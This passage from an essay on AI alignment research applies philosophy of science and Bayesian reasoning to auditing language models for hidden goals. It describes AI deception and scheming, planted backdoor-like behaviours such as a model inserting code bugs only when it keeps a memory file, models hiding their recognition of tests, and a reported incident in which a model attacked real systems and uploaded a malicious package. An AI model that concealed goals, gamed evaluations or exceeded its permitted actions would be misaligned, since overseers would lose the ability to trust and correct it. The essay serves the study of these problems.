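Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to label. Early studies gave them reason to doubt the seemingly natural choice, single neurons, because some neurons responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, labelling single neurons won't work, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts first.

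In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata says that the early image model had design faults that made its later layers overflow, and that weak tools made those layers look even more confused. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with model size and training data unchanged. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main function, if one treats positive and negative activations separately.

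Shone and Dunlap's work at Anthropic supports part of this. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's computation as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. A neuron can still serve unrelated facts on different occasions. The "John" neuron serves two, and adds the same name each time. A neuron that looks confused from its inputs can therefore have a clear output. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

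The dispute is also about how many neurons matter at any moment. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the tested parts of one language model raised its prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest for each word or part of a word. This would discourage researchers who want to explain everything a model does, because their task grows with the model even if every neuron has a clear label.

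There is still evidence for superposition. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that splitting neurons into smaller ones, so that fewer features share each neuron, made networks more accurate. The gain was largest where features had interfered with one another most, as the theory of superposition predicts. Random splits worked nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. The experiments covered small logical tasks and more realistic models, including image classifiers, so they do not contradict Cammarata's figures for language models, and the amount of superposition may vary between networks.

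Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicted in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers would need different tools for different parts of a network, rather than relying on neurons alone. In some image models, for example, the concept of a rabbit takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A method that looks for one feature per concept would split this concept into separate parts.

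These disagreements affect what an audit can establish. If sparse autoencoder features are the wrong units, failing to find a feature for a hidden goal is weak evidence that the model lacks one. If neurons are the right units, researchers can study the network without relying on a second network to translate it. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training, and their auditing methods compare each neuron with the same neuron before that training. Scheming that emerged during a model's original training would be harder to catch this way, because there might be no earlier version without it to use for comparison. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' models, because the designs of those models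 are secret.

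## Applying the accounts when the two conflict

Suppose a company has trained a new model in the usual way. Because of a selection argument, a researcher there thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it has a hidden goal, meaning a long-term goal it conceals from its developers. A team then audits the model by questioning it and examining its activations, and finds no such goal. The researcher has to decide how far to change her mind.

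None of the philosophers wrote about audits like this one. We apply their rules to it ourselves, except where we name an AI researcher who has already done so. The figures in the example are invented.

### What could be false on each side

T is the claim that the model has a hidden goal, and the anomaly E is the clean audit. E contradicts T only if we add an auxiliary assumption, A, that the audit would have found the goal. Anyone who follows Duhem should break A down into its parts:

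- The model stores its goal in a form that the tools can pick out.
- The auditors' questions made the goal active.
- The labels on the probes and features are right.
- The auditors would recognise the evidence if they saw it.
- The model behaved in the audit as it would elsewhere.

The 30 per cent figure also depends on assumptions, for example that gradient descent does not strongly favour models without hidden goals. If that assumption is false, the researcher started with too high an estimate, and the clean audit needs no special explanation.

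Developers can test some of the assumptions behind the theory. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a search of the company's training tasks for any that encouraged its Claude Mythos Preview model to pursue goals far beyond the task, or that made gaining power a useful way to earn reward. The company found none that scored highly. This makes one route to a hidden goal less likely, though the company admits that its checks did not catch every faulty task before training. It also says that rewarding a model for long-range planning could in theory teach it to seek power even if each task looks harmless.

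Several papers have applied the philosophical problem of underdetermination to interpretability. Underdetermination occurs when incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites Quine's later work on the problem and holds that it pervades the field. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) compares it with two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic entities but predict the same results. That paper's experiments used tiny networks, so the problem may be less serious in language models.

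*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a form of the problem that could easily mislead an audit team. Large networks often have several pathways that can produce the same behaviour. If the auditors switch off the component they suspect and nothing changes, they may conclude that it does nothing, when another pathway has taken over.

Quine would have advised the researcher to prefer the simpler explanation, other things being equal. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly proposes a set of explanatory virtues for choosing between explanations of what a network does. "The model has no hidden goal" is simpler than "the model has one and hid it", but a model that was good at scheming would deliberately leave the same clean record, so simplicity is a weak reason for confidence here. The auditors may also have no concept for what the model wants, just as no chemist in 1860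 had a concept of isotopes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts an interpreter starts with.

### Explaining away a clean audit

If the researcher keeps T, she has to say which part of A failed. Lakatos would ask what her explanation newly predicts.

She might suggest that the goal appears only when the model can keep notes from one session to the next. This predicts that an audit that lets it keep notes will find the goal. Anthropic has trained a model that put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit missed this behavior, so in that case the suggestion would have been right, and the auditors could have used it to decide where to look.

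She might suggest instead that the model knew it was being tested. If so, it should behave worse when researchers suppress its internal signs of recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview, the model became somewhat more willing to go along with harmful instructions. There was little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, which a hidden goal should have affected. Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a hidden goal, so the researcher could reply that it might not, but she would then be using a second rescue to defend her first.

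A third possibility is that sparse autoencoder features were the wrong thing to examine, which predicts that an audit based on neurons will succeed where the first one failed. These suggestions are all reasonable because someone can test them. The claim that the goal is too well hidden for any method we have may be true, but it makes no prediction that anyone could check.

Lakatos would let the researcher keep looking as long as she keeps an honest record. If she has explained away four clean audits and none of her explanations led to a successful new prediction, the record should show that her case is degenerating. She should also write down each prediction before the next audit so that she cannot fit it to what the auditors find.

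### How much a clean audit should count

T lacks the protection that Newton's theory had in the lunar case, because its rival, the claim that the model has no hidden goal, predicts a clean audit. In Dorling's terms the rival share is 1, and p(not-A) is simply the miss rate, m. If the audit never raises a false alarm,

new o(T) = m × o(T)

A probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.43, so the result depends on m as follows.

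| Miss rate, m | Odds on a hidden goal after a clean audit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An audit that misses nine goals in ten barely changes the researcher's credence, however thorough it looks. To lower her credence below 5 per cent, the audit would have to miss no more than about 12 per cent of goals.

If the audit does raise false alarms, the multiplier is m / (1 − f). Navaie (2026) suggests in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a model may mask its behaviour so well that a pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". A pass can be such evidence only if m is greater than 1 − f, meaning that schemers pass more often than harmless models do. For example, if the audit wrongly accuses 10 per cent of harmless models but catches only 5 per cent of schemers, a pass multiplies the odds on a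 hidden goal by 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06. But a reported goal would then be evidence that the model is harmless, so the researcher cannot count both results in favour of T.

In the formula, m is the probability of a clean audit if the model has the kind of hidden goal that the selection argument predicts. The miss rate for other behaviours may be very different. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the average miss rate across tools was 49 per cent for the easiest group of models and 78 per cent for the hardest. It also varied between behaviours. On one group of models that were secretly hostile to AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. If the team had measured m as 0.05 on models that flatter people, but the true figure for schemers was 0.9, the researcher would put the probability of a hidden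 goal at 2 per cent instead of 28.

People who disagree about the selection argument are likely to disagree about m as well. Suppose one person starts at Carlsmith's 25 per cent and another at Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent. If both accept an m of 0.4, a clean audit lowers their estimates to about 12 per cent and 0.04 per cent. The miss rate would have to be 0.3 per cent for the first person's estimate to fall to the second's starting point. But someone who expects schemers probably also expects them to hide well, and so may put m at 0.9 and barely change their estimate.

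Repeating the audit helps much only if the misses are independent. Suppose three audits each have a miss rate of 0.4 and their misses are independent. All three will miss a hidden goal 6.4 per cent of the time, so three clean results will lower the probability of a hidden goal from 0.3 to 0.03. But suppose instead that none of the three can detect 30 per cent of hidden goals, perhaps because they all use the same questions. Each audit then misses about 14 per cent of the remaining goals, which keeps its overall miss rate at 0.4. All three together now miss about 30 per cent of hidden goals, so three clean results lower the probability only to 0.11, and further audits of the same sort would hardly lower it.

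So far T has been a claim about one model. A clean audit is much weaker evidence against the selection argument, which implied a 70 per cent chance that this model had no hidden goal, than it is against T. If the argument is right and m is 0.4, audits will come back clean for 82 per cent of models. If it is wrong and hidden goals practically never arise, nearly every audit will be clean. One clean audit multiplies the odds that the argument is right by 0.82, and clean audits of ten models multiply them by 0.14. If m were 0.9, those ten audits would multiply the odds by only 0.74.

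The calculation treats the ten models as independent, although models from one company usually share much of their training. Anthropic relies on that similarity in a related argument. It thinks its earlier models were not good enough at deception to have hidden a coherent goal through so much use, so the lack of warning signs suggests that its training tends not to produce such goals. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because that model was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been over theirs. That seems right, since a more capable model may also be harder to catch.

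### When the audit reports a hidden goal

Now reverse the case. The researcher thinks hidden goals are rare and starts at 0.05, but the audit reports one. Suppose it detects 60 per cent of hidden goals. The formula is

new o(T) = o(T) × (1 − m) / f

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden goal, and the audit flags 30 of them. If f is 0.1, it also flags 95 of the 950 models without one, so only 24 per cent of its reports are correct. If f is 0.01, it wrongly flags 9 or 10 models, and 76 per cent of its reports are correct. Raising the detection rate to 95 per cent while keeping f at 0.1 would increase the share of correct reports to only 33 per cent. The researcher should therefore ask about false alarms before she gives up her theory.

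Interpretability tools can produce spurious findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested a great many points without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result in a language model with random parameters, where a simple probe could tell positive from negative film reviews with some success.

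An audit that makes ten predictions about a model runs the same risk. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) has a separate AI agent, which has not seen the original investigation, try to refute each claim with 100 new queries. The agent accepts a claim only if a statistical test reaches a fixed threshold, such as 5 per cent. This is close to what Mayo recommends, but the number of claims still matters. If an investigator submits ten false claims and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one will pass 40 per cent of the time. With an f of 0.4, the researcher should raise her probability only from 0.05 to 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 per cent for each claim would bring f down to about 0.05, and if the audit still detected 60 per cent of hidden goals, she could raise it to 0.39. Even then, the agent would have confirmed only that the model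 behaves in a certain way, not that a hidden goal is the reason.

False alarms may also become more common when auditors move to a new setting. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect deceptive answers and set their thresholds to catch a chosen share of lies. When the probes were trained on a different kind of data from the data they were used on, catching a high share of lies could push false alarms to impractical levels. A company therefore cannot measure f once on convenient examples and assume it applies to a new model.

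Models on which to measure f are also hard to find, because nobody can be sure that a particular model has no hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models kept whatever quirks the original Llama model had. If an investigator reported one of these quirks, the scoring would count a correct discovery as a mistake.

### Franklin's strategies as checks on an audit

Most of the strategies physicists use to defend a result have a counterpart in auditing. This table matches them with the error rates they would help to measure or reduce.

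| Strategy in physics | Check on an audit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Audit models with planted goals | m |
| Reproducing a known distortion | Steer a harmless model in a way known to cause false confessions, and see whether the auditors believe them | f |
| Eliminating other explanations | Test whether role-play, a learned reflex or a mistaken belief explains the behaviour | f |
| Intervention | Change the model's situation or activations and predict what it will do | f |
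| Independent confirmation | Repeat the audit with a method that makes different assumptions | Both |
| Statistical arguments | Allow for the number of claims | f |
| Blind analysis | Mix models with and without planted goals, and fix the thresholds before the auditors know which is which | Both |

Auditors already know to look for one distortion. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

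Mayo's idea of a severe test shows how much calibration a company would need. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven of the planted models it tried. A method with a miss rate of 35 per cent would also find all seven about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence only that the miss rate, m, is below about 0.35 for models of that kind. To show to the same standard that m is below 0.05, a team would have to find the goal in 59 out of 59 models, which is more models than Sheshadri and colleagues' main collection contains. Showing that the false-alarm rate, f, is below 0.01 would take 299 harmless models with no false alarms.

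Anthropic has audited deliberately misaligned models four times and missed one, the model that relied on a memory file. Four trials are very weak evidence that m is a quarter. Even if the true miss rate were 75 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of missing no more than one. The four exercises also used different models and methods.

Intervention has already been used to correct one mistaken conclusion. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The developers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets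 were simulated.

If that belief had explained what Mythos 5 did, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and added such evidence. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. The model's activations only weakly suggested that some of its statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task, so this was not a case of scheming.

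The incident also shows why independent confirmation requires different assumptions. The monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated. A small sample scored by one person suggests that outside confirmation is also rare. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations.

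### How far planted goals resemble real ones

The company can learn about real hidden goals from calibration on planted ones only if the two are alike. Collins raised the same objection to calibrating gravitational-wave detectors with sound pulses, but physicists could at least test each difference Weber proposed between a pulse and a real wave. AI researchers have no confirmed example of a hidden goal that arose in ordinary training, so they know much less about which differences matter.

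One likely difference, according to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, is whether the deceiver acts on a belief about another's mind. A stick insect deceives birds without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner will think. Someone who bluffs at poker does act on a belief about the other player's mind. A model trained to give wrong answers to anybody named Alice could be more like the dog, so whether a tool detects this kind of reflex may not show whether it can detect planning. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes in closely related scenarios to see whether it adjusts its deception as a planner would.

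Some models may barely show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* first checked 13 of the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Only seven qualified, by showing their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than an untrained model did. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much, and counting those failures would make m look too high.

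Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to ensure that their models really had something to conceal. They trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, including one that believes its user is a woman and denies it when asked. If the belief is real, it should show up in tasks unlike those used in training. In one test, the model had to translate into French a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's sex. The better of the two base models used the belief as intended in 78 per cent of such cases.

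They then tried several lie detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. A balanced accuracy of 0.50 means that m equals 1 − f, so a clean result would not change the researcher's odds. At 0.65, with an f of 0.01, a clean result would lower her probability only from 0.3 to 0.23. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had chosen training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave the judge an advantage.

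They also point out a circularity. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers have to detect its real belief, so they can calibrate only on lies that some method can already detect. The calibration set therefore leaves out the hardest cases, and the measured m may be too low.

*Did you lie?* also shows how much a small calibration error can matter. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of prompted lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73 per cent. If the corrected rate applied to our audit, a clean result would leave a 10 per cent probability of a hidden goal, instead of the 2 per cent implied by the reported rate.

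More recent results are better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on sabotage and reports that most of them scored above 0.90 on the largest models. That score is the chance that a probe ranks a random case of sabotage above a random harmless one. It does not determine m or f, which depend on the chosen threshold. The paper also compared how much sabotage each detector caught, but it set the thresholds on the test data, so the false alarm rate could be higher on other data. The results suggest that m for some kinds of deception may fall as models grow, but they do not show this for a model that is hiding a goal from its developers.

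### Models that recognise tests

A scheming model that recognises an audit can behave well until the audit ends. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but revealed that it had noticed in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Anthropic likewise says the later Mythos 5 often recognises tests and does not always say so.

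Test recognition raises m, the chance that a schemer passes every test, but it is not evidence of scheming, because an honest model can recognise tests too. Suppose a schemer recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but reveals itself in 90 per cent of the rest. The miss rate for one test is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. If recognising one test were independent of recognising another, ten tests would bring m down to 0.14. But if every artificial test contains the same clues, the model may recognise all ten, which would keep m close to 1.

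Interpretability has an advantage here because a model might behave well in a test while its goal is still active internally. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals. However, the advantage depends on the quality of the tools, and a goal may not be active at all if nothing in the test is relevant to it.

Another approach is to watch the model at work, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic treats its staff's everyday use of Mythos Preview as its main protection against this problem. But ordinary work may never offer a schemer the opportunity it is waiting for, and it did not bring out the bugs in the model with the memory file. Audits before release also gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the Mythos 5 attack. Anthropic had never run a test in which a security exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality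 and had no permitted solution. This gap in the audits is a more ordinary failure than auditors being deceived by a model, but it would also hide a schemer.

### What the company can use now

Since nobody has measured m for goals that arise in ordinary training, Mayo would say that the clean audit does not yet show whether the model has a hidden goal. The company still has to decide how to use the model, so it can do the Bayesian calculation for several values of m and see whether its decision changes. If it would give the model access to sensitive systems when the probability of a hidden goal is 2 per cent but not when it is 28 per cent, it should try to measure m better before debating the selection argument further.

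| Account | What it asks for | Can the company get it now? | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duhem and Quine | A list of what the selection argument and the audit each assume | Yes, though the list will be incomplete | Where to look for the error |
| Lakatos | A new prediction from every rescue, written down before the next audit | Yes | Whether the defence of a hidden goal is making progress, but not when to give it up |
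| Dorling, Howson and Urbach | A starting probability, m and f | Only as rough ranges | How far to change one's mind, given those figures |
| Franklin | Planted goals, harmless controls, interventions and methods with different weaknesses | Partly, since planted goals may differ from real ones | Whether to trust a particular finding |
| Mayo | An audit that would very probably have exposed the goal | For some planted behaviours, but not for a capable model that hides its goal | Which narrow claims the audit supports |
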